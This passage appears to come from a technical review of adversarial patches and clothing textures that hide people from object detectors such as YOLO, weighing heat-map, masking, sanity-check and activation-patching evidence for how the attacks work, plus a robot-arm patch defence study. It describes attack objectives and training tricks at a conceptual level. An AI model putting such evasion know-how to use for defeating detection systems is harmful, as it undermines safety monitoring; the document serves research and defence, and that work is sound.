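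In several AdvSerial samples, the detector reported the person as something else. YOLOv5 multiplies objectness by the class score, so if such a label passed the study's usual threshold of 0.5, objectness must also have been above 0.5. In that case there was still strong evidence for an object in the network, which doesn't fit the idea that the pattern erases evidence in general, although the features specific to people may have been weak in those images.

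### Energy and changed heat maps

Tan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DOEPatch*, had already compared heat maps on a larger scale. They trained patches against several detectors at once and described the attack as lowering the "energy" of the person category. For one detector, with $f_j$ as the confidence that box $j$ contains a person, the quantity they minimised is

$$L_{\text{obj}}=\mathbb{E}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\max(f_j,\mu)$$

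The threshold $\mu$ keeps the optimiser from working on boxes that already score low. Any score below $\mu$ counts as $\mu$, so if $\mu$ is 0.5, boxes with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 contribute $0.9+0.6+0.5=2.0$. The sum reaches its minimum of 1.5 once all three scores are below 0.5.

"Energy" is thus another name for the detector's confidence. Tan and colleagues define low energy as a good match between an image and a label, but they minimise the "person" energy to hide people, which by that definition should make the label fit better. Reading energy as confidence removes the contradiction, but then saying that the patch works by lowering energy only restates the aim of the training.

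Tan and colleagues also counted the candidate boxes for each category before and after an attack. After the attack, there were far fewer boxes for "person" and more for some other categories. In their examples, YOLOv2 detected a teddy bear, YOLOv3 an apple and Faster R-CNN a potted plant. They conclude that raising the energy of other categories lowers the energy of "person". This can happen through the class scores in YOLOv2, because those scores add up to a fixed total, but not in YOLOv3, which scores each class separately.

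Tan and colleagues made their heat maps with VGG16, a classifier trained on ImageNet, instead of the detectors they had attacked. The maps therefore show how a different network responds to the patch. The standard 1,000 ImageNet categories don't include a general "person" class, so it is unclear which VGG16 output could correspond to the person the detectors missed.

They then measured what share of the map inside the person's box differed between the clean and attacked images, and averaged it over 288 INRIA photographs. The three patches below were trained on different detectors. "Faster R-CNN" here is a version built on VGG16.

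| Detectors used for training | Share of map changed | AP on YOLOv2 | AP on YOLOv3 | AP on Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2, YOLOv3 | 60.92% | 13.19% | 29.20% | 60.91% |
| YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN | 68.27% | 59.64% | 45.09% | 47.10% |
| All three | 64.96% | 27.90% | 45.35% | 46.23% |

The patch that changed the map least was the strongest on both YOLO detectors but the weakest on Faster R-CNN, perhaps because Faster R-CNN is more closely related to the network behind the maps. With only three patches, this pattern may be chance, but how much a patch changes the map does not predict how well it hides people from YOLO.

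A changed heat map shows that the classifier responds differently when the patch is present, but not whether heat rose or fell, or whether the change was related to the missed detection. The 60.92% also lacks a baseline. Tan and colleagues tested a noise patch and a plain blue one on the detectors, which barely lowered YOLOv2's average precision (from 80.68% to about 77%), but they did not report how much these patches changed the heat maps. If the blue patch changed 55% of the map, most of the 60.92% would come from putting any object on the chest. If it changed only 5%, more of the change could be attributed to the adversarial pattern, but the figure would still not distinguish suppression from capture.

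### Feature magnitude without a clean image

Huang and colleagues also directly measured the average magnitude of the feature vectors for four patterns and the size of the jump in features across a seam. These measurements come from YOLOv2, whereas the t-SNE plot and the confidence scores come from YOLOv5n.

| Pattern | Jump across the seam | Mean feature magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| T-SEA | 0.775 | 3.424 |
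| Whole-garment texture (2022) | 0.857 | 3.508 |
| AdvReal | 0.727 | 3.627 |
| AdvSerial | 0.558 | 3.207 |

The magnitude for AdvSerial is about 12% lower than for AdvReal, which Huang and colleagues interpret as global suppression. But the table has no row for people without a pattern. If their value were 3.0, all four patterns would have raised the activity, AdvSerial by less than AdvReal, while a value of 4.0 would mean that all four lowered it, including the one said to capture attention. The table also gives no spread, so readers cannot tell whether the 12% difference exceeds ordinary variation.

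Their classification of the other patterns doesn't match the numbers well either. They cite the whole-garment texture as an example of suppression, but it has the second-highest magnitude of the four.

Huang and colleagues attribute AdvSerial's low magnitude to its smooth seams. They argue that sharp seams cause extra activity unrelated to people. If so, the lower magnitude would show that the detector responds less to seams, but it would not be evidence about features for heads or shoulders. The explanation also fails for AdvReal, which has smaller jumps than T-SEA and the whole-garment texture but a higher magnitude than both.

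A white garment would make a good control. It has no printed seams and probably causes little activity, but in the simulation it seldom hid anyone from YOLOv2. If its average magnitude were 3.2 or less, that would show that a low average is not enough to hide a person. An average over all channels is too coarse in any case, because a pattern could halve the response of the channels for people and double that of others, and the average might not change.

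### Cutting and re-stitching the texture

The strongest evidence for a difference comes from an experiment in which Huang and colleagues changed how the tiles of each pattern join and tested whether people stayed hidden from YOLOv5n. AdvReal worked when they placed its tiles side by side, but stopped working when they stitched the tiles together along irregular cuts. AdvSerial still hid people in various postures after its tiles were stitched this way.

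The stitching method, called quilting, comes from computer graphics. Neighbouring tiles overlap, and the program looks for a path through the overlap where they differ least. It keeps one tile on each side of the path, so the seam is hard to see. AdvSerial's version also steers the path away from pixels that the detector's score is sensitive to.

Huang and colleagues argue that attention capture requires an exact arrangement of pixels, which the cuts destroy, and that suppression does not. *AdvReal* contradicts the first claim, reporting that its pattern stayed effective even with large parts covered. Against YOLOv5 in good light, the version trained on YOLOv2 succeeded in 81.08% of cases at two metres and 97.30% at four, although the camera records less detail from farther away. The paper concludes that the patch "does not depend on certain specific pixels". Covering, unlike cutting, leaves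 the rest of the pattern in place, so both sets of results can be correct. But the *AdvReal* results make a general dependence on exact pixels unlikely.

A difference in training offers a simpler explanation. The AdvSerial program stitched the texture before measuring the detector's scores, so the optimiser could correct any damage the cuts did. The AdvReal pattern was cut only after training. Patterns usually withstand a disturbance better if they were trained with it, whatever their mechanism.

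*Adversarial Texture* showed in 2022 that random cropping during training can produce a texture that works from any part of the fabric. Two other attacks used cropping without needing a new loss aimed at features. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods in the Physical World* (2025) describes one that uses the ordinary loss, the highest detection score in the image. Cheng and colleagues added cropping to the training of DePatch to make a version that can repeat across clothing.

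Huang and colleagues also use the same comparison to support two different claims. When describing their method, they cite it as evidence that their careful choice of seams protects the pattern, and later as evidence that suppression is inherently resistant to stitching. If suppression were inherently resistant, the choice of seams should matter little. They write that standard quilting destroys "shape-suppressing patterns", so a suppressing pattern can fail after stitching too.

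Separating the effects of training from those of mechanism would require testing two more textures: AdvReal retrained with stitching, and AdvSerial trained without stitching and stitched afterwards. The table shows the predictions for stitched clothing under each explanation.

| Texture | If the mechanism decides | If the training decides |
|---|---|---|
| AdvReal, trained without stitching | Fails | Fails |
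| AdvReal, retrained with stitching | Fails | Works |
| AdvSerial, trained without stitching | Works | Fails |
| AdvSerial, trained with stitching | Works | Works |

The published comparison covers only the first and last rows, where the predictions agree. Huang and colleagues trained something close to the missing AdvSerial texture. Without stitching but with the rest of the method, its success rate on YOLOv5n was 86.22%, compared with 89.85% for the full method. The pattern therefore works well without stitching, but they do not report what happens when that version is stitched after training. If the retrained AdvReal succeeded, its features would need to be measured again, because the new training might also have changed the mechanism.

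### Controls for the features themselves

The stitching test can remove a bad argument for two mechanisms, but it can't identify either mechanism. A test meant to identify them should have the same people wear each pattern, a scrambled version of each, and an ordinary busy print, with the same poses, detector and garment area. Scrambling keeps the colours and most of the fine detail, so it separates the effect of the arrangement from the effect of wearing a conspicuous shirt.

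The most useful features are those over the head, hands and other uncovered parts, where the pixels are identical in every condition. The researchers should choose the channels for these parts beforehand and report their raw values for all images. If AdvSerial suppresses person features, these values should fall well below those for the ordinary print. If AdvReal works by capture alone, they should stay about the same while other channels respond strongly to the pattern. Comparing images with equally low person scores would help avoid mistaking a difference in the attacks' strength for a difference in how they work.

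Limiting the unusually strong channels, as in the test proposed for clipping, could not replace these measurements, because the detector might recover with both patterns. A strong response to the texture can either outweigh the person's features or weaken them, and only the features over the head and hands would show which had happened.

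## Tests of whether heat maps show what a detector uses

Heat-map methods start from one chosen output, but a successful hiding attack leaves no detected box over the person. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, argue that gradient methods can't explain a missed object because they have "no starting point to propagate from". This is true of the final list of detections, but YOLOv2 scores all 845 candidate boxes before it applies the threshold, and a gradient can start from any of them, however low its score. The difficulty is deciding which candidate corresponds to the missed person.

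### Choosing a box for a missing person

One pedestrian's centre lies in column 6, row 7 of the grid. When he holds an ordinary board, his highest-scoring box comes from that cell and scores 0.81. When he holds an adversarial patch instead, the same candidate box scores 0.05. His highest-scoring box then comes from the cell below, scores 0.31 and covers mostly his legs.

A heat map for the box that scored 0.31, just below the threshold, shows the remaining evidence for a person and will probably highlight the legs. But this box has the highest score because the patch affected it least, so its map shows little about how the patch lowered the other boxes' scores.

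A map for the candidate that detected the man in the image with the ordinary board can help investigate why that detection was lost. This is the most useful choice for testing the three accounts because it compares the same network output in both images. But the network recomputes the coordinates for each image, so one has to check that the candidate still describes roughly the same box.

One can also explain all five boxes of the cell that contains the person's centre, to see what the network computes where it should report him. This works without a clean image for comparison, but the original detection may have come from a neighbouring cell, and two people standing close together can share a cell.

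These maps can differ without any being wrong, so a published heat map of a hidden person is hard to interpret unless the paper specifies which box and score it explains.

### Masking the image at random

D-RISE, a method by Petsiuk and colleagues, does not use gradients. It extends the method for classifiers that Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) introduced in *RISE*. D-RISE covers random parts of the image, runs the detector on the masked image and records how closely the result matches the original detection. Most of their examples used 5,000 masks, each made from a 16 × 16 grid in which every square had a probability of one half of staying visible.

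The user describes the detection to explain as a target $d_t$, with a box $L_t$ and class probabilities $P_t$. For every candidate $d_j$ in a masked image, D-RISE computes a similarity score:

$$s(d_t,d_j)=\text{IOU}(L_t,L_j)\times\frac{P_t\cdot P_j}{\lVert P_t\rVert\,\lVert P_j\rVert}\times O_j$$

The middle factor is the cosine similarity of the class probabilities, and $O_j$ is the candidate's objectness. (For detectors without an objectness score, the last factor drops out.) If a candidate has an IOU of 0.8 with the target, a class similarity of 0.95 and an objectness of 0.6, its score is 0.456. The best score among all candidates becomes the weight $w_i$ of the mask $M_i$, and the heat map is the weighted sum of the masks:

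$$H=\sum_i w_i M_i$$

A pixel ends up hot if the detection tended to survive when that pixel was visible.

D-RISE can explain a missed person because its target doesn't have to be something the detector reported. In an example from Petsiuk and colleagues, the detector missed a backpack, but the map highlights its straps. They suggest that the network still recognises such parts and probably fails at a later step.

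D-RISE can also show evidence against a person, which the ReLU in Grad-CAM removes. Suppose the best similarity is 0.6 when a mask covers the patch but not the body, 0.1 when it covers neither and 0.05 whenever it covers the body. Averaging over the masks that leave each region visible gives 0.35 for the body, 0.2 for an irrelevant piece of background and 0.075 for the patch, so the patch appears colder than the background.

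The masks may damage the patch too often for this to work. On a 416-pixel image, each grid square is 26 pixels wide, so a patch 60 pixels wide touches at least nine squares. All nine stay visible in about one mask in 512, or about 10 of the 5,000. For a pattern as fragile as the 2019 one, the map would mostly be based on images in which the attack has already failed. Keeping the patch whole in half of the images and replacing it with an ordinary board in the other half would avoid this.

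Petsiuk and colleagues also tested D-RISE on a detector in which they had planted a weakness. They trained YOLOv3 on COCO images in which a coloured dot marked one corner of the box around every fire hydrant or stop sign. When they later placed the dot on empty background, the detector could report a hydrant there, and the heat map highlighted the dot. This is good evidence because they knew in advance what the heat map should highlight. However, they show only a few examples and don't give a success rate. The test also differs from a hiding attack because the dot added a detection instead of removing one.

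### Gradients for a single object

Zhao and Chan (2023), in *ODAM*, returned to gradients but computed them for one detection at a time. For an output $Y$ of the chosen box and feature maps $A^k$, the heat map is

$$H=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \Phi\Big(\frac{\partial Y}{\partial A^k}\Big)\circ A^k\Big)$$

where $\circ$ multiplies two grids cell by cell. This is close to the localised Grad-CAM of Saha and colleagues, with an added smoothing step $\Phi$ that blurs the gradient over an area suited to the object's size. One map takes about 2 milliseconds, whereas D-RISE with 5,000 masks takes about three minutes per image on the same detector.

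The output $Y$ can be any number the network computes differentiably, including a box coordinate. In one example, the heat map for a surfboard's box linked the box's misplaced right edge to a person's leg. In another, the detector wrongly reported a motorcycle on top of a person repairing a wheel, and the map highlighted two real motorcycles parked nearby. $Y$ could also be an objectness score below the threshold, so ODAM can be applied to a hidden person. However, its ReLU conceals a patch that lowers the score, as Grad-CAM's does.

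### Deletion and insertion

Two tests compare a heat map with the detector's behaviour. Deletion removes pixels from hottest to coolest and tracks the detector's score. Insertion adds pixels to an empty image in the same order and also tracks the score. If the hottest pixels are the ones that matter to the detector, the score should fall quickly during deletion and rise quickly during insertion, so the area under the score curve should be small for deletion and large for insertion.

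The table shows results on two single-stage detectors. Petsiuk and colleagues tested YOLOv3, and Zhao and Chan tested FCOS. The two groups used different scales, so the values can be compared only within one detector.

| Detector | Heat map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | Plain gradients | 0.0464 | 0.4561 |
| YOLOv3 | Grad-CAM | 0.0762 | 0.4050 |
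| YOLOv3 | D-RISE | 0.0440 | 0.5622 |
| FCOS | Grad-CAM | 92.79 | 36.78 |
| FCOS | D-RISE | 73.35 | 43.35 |
| FCOS | ODAM | 72.68 | 50.33 |

Grad-CAM does worst on both detectors, as expected, because it highlights every person even when the map is meant to explain the detection of only one. D-RISE and ODAM are almost equal on deletion, and ODAM is better on insertion. The YOLOv3 comparison is somewhat biased towards D-RISE, because Petsiuk and colleagues measured success with the same similarity score that D-RISE uses to build its maps.

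D-RISE did much worse on CrowdHuman, a dataset in which every object is a person. Its hottest point fell inside the right person's box in only 1.5% of cases, compared with 82.6% on COCO. ODAM achieved 95.5% on CrowdHuman. Zhao and Chan explain that with a single category, the class probabilities carry little information about which detection survived. D-RISE may therefore be unreliable on a detector trained only on pedestrians, although it could still use the objectness score if the detector has one.

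Scores of this last type, which reward heat inside the object, are unsuitable for testing the context account. If a detector uses the surroundings, a faithful map will show heat there and lose points for it. Deletion and insertion don't have this problem, but both groups applied them to objects that the detector had found. For a hidden person, deleting the patch should make the score rise rather than fall. As with greying out hot pixels, a good result would confirm only that the map had located the patch.

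### Heat maps from networks with random weights

A heat map can look convincing because it traces the outlines in a photograph, which are there regardless of what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a test to detect such maps. They replaced a trained classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer or all at once, and compared the heat maps before and after. A map that hardly changes can't explain what the network learned. For the linear model $f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, the gradient is $(w_1,w_2)$, so a gradient map changes whenever the weights do.

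A second version of the test compares a network trained on correct labels with one trained on shuffled labels. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that two widely used methods, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, were insensitive to both the weights and the training data, while ordinary Grad-CAM passed. All these results are for classifiers.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that the test's outcome depends on the images. If a photograph contains only one object, the maps from a trained network and a random one may both highlight it. When each image contained two objects and only one determined the label, the trained network's maps highlighted that object and the random network's maps looked different. Guided backpropagation passed this version. Failing the original test therefore doesn't prove that a method is useless, but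 it does show that a plausible map of a single object is weak evidence of what the network uses.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) applied the weight test to two single-stage detectors, SSD512 and EfficientDet-D0, and to Faster R-CNN. They made heat maps with guided backpropagation, integrated gradients (which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one) and a smoothed version of each. They inspected how the maps for 15 COCO images changed when all the weights were random, and rated each combination of detector and method on six visual criteria, with a maximum score of 7.

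EfficientDet-D0 scored 7 with all four methods, and SSD512 scored 5 because its maps still traced edges. On Faster R-CNN, integrated gradients scored 5 but guided backpropagation scored only 1, because the random network produced a checkerboard pattern. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the detector matters more than the method. This may be partly because guided backpropagation differs from plain gradients only in how it treats ReLUs. EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, so the two methods are nearly the same on that detector.

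Their conclusion is also less clear than one would expect from the scores. They write that every method passed because the maps changed, but in captions in the same paper they write that Faster R-CNN failed. They tested neither YOLO nor Grad-CAM, the combination that appears most often in work on patches that hide people. Petsiuk and colleagues report that randomizing the detector's weights made D-RISE maps unintelligible, and Zhao and Chan show a similar result for ODAM, but neither group reports how much the maps changed.

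### Heat where the network cannot see

Grad-CAM passes the test with random weights but can still highlight parts of an image that don't affect the output. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) showed this in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* with a modified VGG16 classifier. Its last convolutional layer has a 14 × 14 grid, and they permanently set to zero all weights connecting the lower nine rows to the rest of the network. They traced this back to the input and found that the bottom 54 of 224 pixel rows, 24% of the image, could not influence the output.

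The network still worked reasonably well, with the right answer in first place for 66.5% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the block. They then made 100 composite images, each with one animal in the visible part and another of the same species in the invisible part, and a further 100 with an image generator. For every heat map $\Lambda$ they computed

$$\mu=\frac{\lVert\Lambda_{\text{invisible}}\rVert_2}{\lVert\Lambda\rVert_2}$$

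A correct map would give 0, while heat spread evenly over the whole image would give about 0.49.

| Method | Composite images | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.227 | 0.216 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.288 | 0.285 |
| Score-CAM | 0.199 | 0.185 |
| Eigen-CAM | 0.517 | 0.558 |
| HiResCAM | 0 | 0 |

The error comes from the same averaging that made Grad-CAM highlight three boats when Saha and colleagues asked about one. If a channel matters in the upper half of the grid, its activity in the lower half also adds heat to the map, even though nothing in the lower half affects the output.

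Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved a version of this for a small untrained network. It has one convolutional layer and one linear layer, with the lower half of the grid disconnected. With more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM heat is above zero wherever the image is not black, including in the disconnected half. This is partly because the ReLU removes negative values. With random weights, the sum at each position is as likely to be negative as positive, so removing the negative values leaves an average above zero. The proof covers only untrained networks, so the experiment with the trained VGG16 was needed.

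HiResCAM avoids the error by multiplying gradients and activations cell by cell, as ODAM and the localised Grad-CAM do. But it makes the opposite error, because its maps were always cold over the bottom 61% of the image when only the bottom 24% was invisible. The pixels in between affect the output through the receptive fields of cells higher up, and HiResCAM assigns their influence to those cells.

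The experiments and the proof concern classifiers, but the opposite mistake should be especially serious in YOLOv2. Raw objectness is a weighted sum of values in a single cell of the last feature layer, so a cell-by-cell map drawn at that layer can show heat only in that cell. If a patch in the corner of the image hid a person by changing this cell, the map would show no heat in the corner. The missing heat would result from the choice of layer, but a reader might take it as evidence against the context account. Drawing the map at an earlier layer would reduce the problem.

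### An attack built from relevance maps

In *Relevance Attack on Detectors*, Chen, He and colleagues (2020) impaired detectors by attacking their heat maps, which suggests that the maps are related to what detectors use. They used relevance maps, which divide the output among the units of each earlier layer in proportion to their contributions, until every pixel has a share. They extended the method to cover 20 outputs at once, then changed the image step by step to lower the total relevance. Unlike a patch, the change was faint and covered the whole image.

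Chen and colleagues computed the changes on YOLOv3 and also tested them on other detectors. On YOLOv3, mAP fell from 33.4% to 0.7%. It also fell from 29.3% to 14.6% on SSD512, from 38.1% to 16.3% on RetinaNet, from 40.7% to 17.0% on Faster R-CNN and from 53.9% to 35.0% on EfficientDet. They attribute this transfer to the maps, which they say look alike for different detectors.

The results show that relevance maps are connected to something that detectors share. They don't show that the maps accurately reflect what a detector uses, because the relevance at the output is computed from the class probabilities. An attack that lowers the relevance can therefore lower the detector's scores for reasons that have little to do with where the heat appears on the map. Liang and colleagues also hid people with patches that no longer stood out on the heat map, so a patch's effect on the detector doesn't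 always match its prominence on the map.

The argument for transfer also makes heat maps less useful for explaining a particular detector. Chen and colleagues describe the maps as depending on the image and not on the model, as long as the model is well trained. If so, the maps show where the objects are better than they show how one network finds them. Zhao and Chan used a different method and found that detectors which all recognised the same object highlighted different regions of it. Which view is right for YOLO may depend as much on the method as on the network.

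### Pixels that are enough for a detection

Another approach is to change the image and see which pixels the detection depends on. Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Out-of-the-box*, looked for minimal sufficient pixel sets. Such a set still produces the detection when a neutral value replaces every other pixel, but no pixels can be removed from it without losing the detection. Their tool finds these sets by repeatedly covering parts of the image, without access to the network's internals. Their attack, BlackCAtt, then changes only pixels from the set.

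On COCO images, 62.45% of the sets were at least partly outside the detected box. This fits the context account, but the figure includes sets with only a few pixels just beyond the box's edge, and those pixels may still belong to the object's outline.

To test whether the outside pixels matter, they applied simple changes such as blur and noise to different parts of each set. On a recent YOLO network, changing pixels inside the box removed the detection in 7.8% of cases, and changing pixels outside it did so in 3.3%. The changes that removed a detection covered an average of about 948 pixels outside the box and 3,001 inside. On RT-DETR, a transformer-based detector, both rates were 0.1% or less. So YOLO detections sometimes depend on pixels outside the box, but these simple changes seldom removed a detection.

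A more elaborate version of BlackCAtt removed 28.39% of detections on YOLO within a limit on visible change, while noise in a band around the box removed 9.96%. A related version that ranked the pixels with D-RISE instead of the researchers' own causal tool removed 32.67%, so the ordinary heat map was evidently good enough for choosing where to attack.

Navaratnarajah and colleagues also restricted existing attacks to the sufficient set. One attack, which could change half a percent of the image, removed 76.9% of detections when it could use pixels anywhere, but only 64.1% when restricted to the set. Pixels outside the set must therefore matter too. The researchers suggest that an image may contain several sufficient sets, of which they found and attacked one.

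The method could help explain how worn patches work. Suppose the head and shoulders of a person holding an ordinary board form a sufficient set. If an adversarial patch on the chest leaves these pixels untouched and the detector still misses the person, the patch must be doing more than covering evidence. But this test would not distinguish feature suppression from attention capture, since both happen inside the network.

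### Copying activations from one run to another

Activation patching, which is unrelated to adversarial patches, replaces the activation of a component inside the network. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, describe three versions, in which the replacement is zero, the component's average activation over many inputs, or its activation on a different input. In their example, a network classifies one recording as a vacuum cleaner and another as rain. When they copied the output of one early component from the vacuum-cleaner run into the rain run, the raw score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753 and the network's classification changed.

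For a hidden person, the two runs should use the same photograph, once with an ordinary board and once with the adversarial patch pasted in the same place. All other pixels are then identical. The researcher records the activations in both runs, copies a chosen group from the board run into the patch run, and lets the rest of the network compute its output. With $t$ as the raw objectness of the box that found the person with the board, the share of the loss that the copied values restore is

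$$R=\frac{t_{\text{copied}}-t_{\text{patch}}}{t_{\text{board}}-t_{\text{patch}}}$$

At the last layer of YOLOv2 this calculation is easy, because the difference between the two runs splits exactly into one part per channel:

$$t_{\text{board}}-t_{\text{patch}}=\sum_{k=1}^{1024}w_k\big(A_k^{\text{board}}-A_k^{\text{patch}}\big)$$

In a two-channel example, the body channel has a weight of 1 and the texture channel has a weight of −1.2. With the board, the body channel is 3.4 and the texture channel is 1, so $t=2.2$. With the patch, they are 2.4 and 3, so $t=-1.2$. The weaker body channel accounts for 1.0 of the 3.4 points lost, and the stronger texture channel accounts for 2.4. Copying only the body channel's value from the board image into the patch image restores 29% of the loss, while copying only the texture channel's value restores 71%. In this example, the patch works mostly by attention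 capture at the last layer, with some feature suppression.

But the texture response could have weakened the body channel, so the researcher has to repeat the copying at earlier layers, with different groups of cells. Copying only the cells over the head and legs tests whether weaker features there account for the loss. Copying only the cells outside the person's box tests whether the patch works through the surroundings, as the context account predicts. The researcher can also copy each group in the other direction, from the patch run into the board run. If the person then disappears, even though the picture has no adversarial patch, the changes in those cells are enough to hide the person.

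Full copying needs a separate run through the network for each group. Cirillo and colleagues describe an approximation, attribution patching, that needs only two forward runs and one backward run for all the groups together. It multiplies the difference between the two activations by the gradient of the output. At YOLOv2's last layer, the result is exact for raw objectness. In earlier layers it can be far off, because the formula assumes small changes and a patch may cause large ones. A weakness of full copying is that it can produce combinations of activations that no real photograph would cause.

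### Suppressing a patch-related feature in a robot

*Detect and Suppress* (Horiba, Aoki and colleagues, October 2026) reports an intervention on a feature linked to adversarial patches. The study used two models that control a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction, not a person detector. The patches made the models choose the wrong movements.

Horiba and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents an activation as a combination of a few learned features. They switched a patch on and off while the robot worked and selected the feature whose activity followed the patch most consistently. Whenever a separate classifier flagged the patch, the program subtracted part of that feature from the activations.

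The table shows the share of 500 attempts in which the robot completed its task. The patch appeared for 3 or 10 short intervals per attempt.

| Model | Intervals with the patch | No defence | Suppression on alarm | Constant suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 3 | 46.8% | 49.2% | 9.4% |
| π0.5 | 10 | 26.0% | 32.4% | 16.2% |
| SmolVLA | 3 | 18.6% | 19.6% | 18.4% |
| SmolVLA | 10 | 6.2% | 7.6% | 4.8% |

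Only the gain from 26.0% to 32.4% is larger than chance would readily produce in 500 attempts. In that setting, suppressing the selected feature also worked better than suppressing randomly chosen ones, though some of those helped a little. Without an attack, constant suppression lowered π0.5's success rate from 54.4% to 35.2%. The model therefore relies on the feature for its normal work, so the feature is not just a marker for patches.

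The same defence worked far better against an unoptimised picture of a robot gripper, raising π0.5's success rate from 4.4% to 33.6% with 10 intervals. The defence can therefore counteract a misleading object, but this doesn't show that an optimised patch causes failures in the same way.

Horiba and colleagues chose the feature because it was active when the patch was present, not because it caused the failure. SpaNN's signal in YOLOv2 has the same limitation. A test on YOLO would have to select features by their effect on the person's objectness and also measure the features of the head and legs. The robot models have no box scores, and the study did not measure whether features of the objects in view became weaker.

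The intervention also failed when the patch stayed in view throughout. π0.5 succeeded in 12.4% of attempts without a defence and 9.0% with it. With perfect knowledge of when the patch was present, the rate was lower still, at 7.4%. Constant visibility is the condition closest to a hiding attack, because a patch on a shirt stays in view for as long as its wearer faces the camera.
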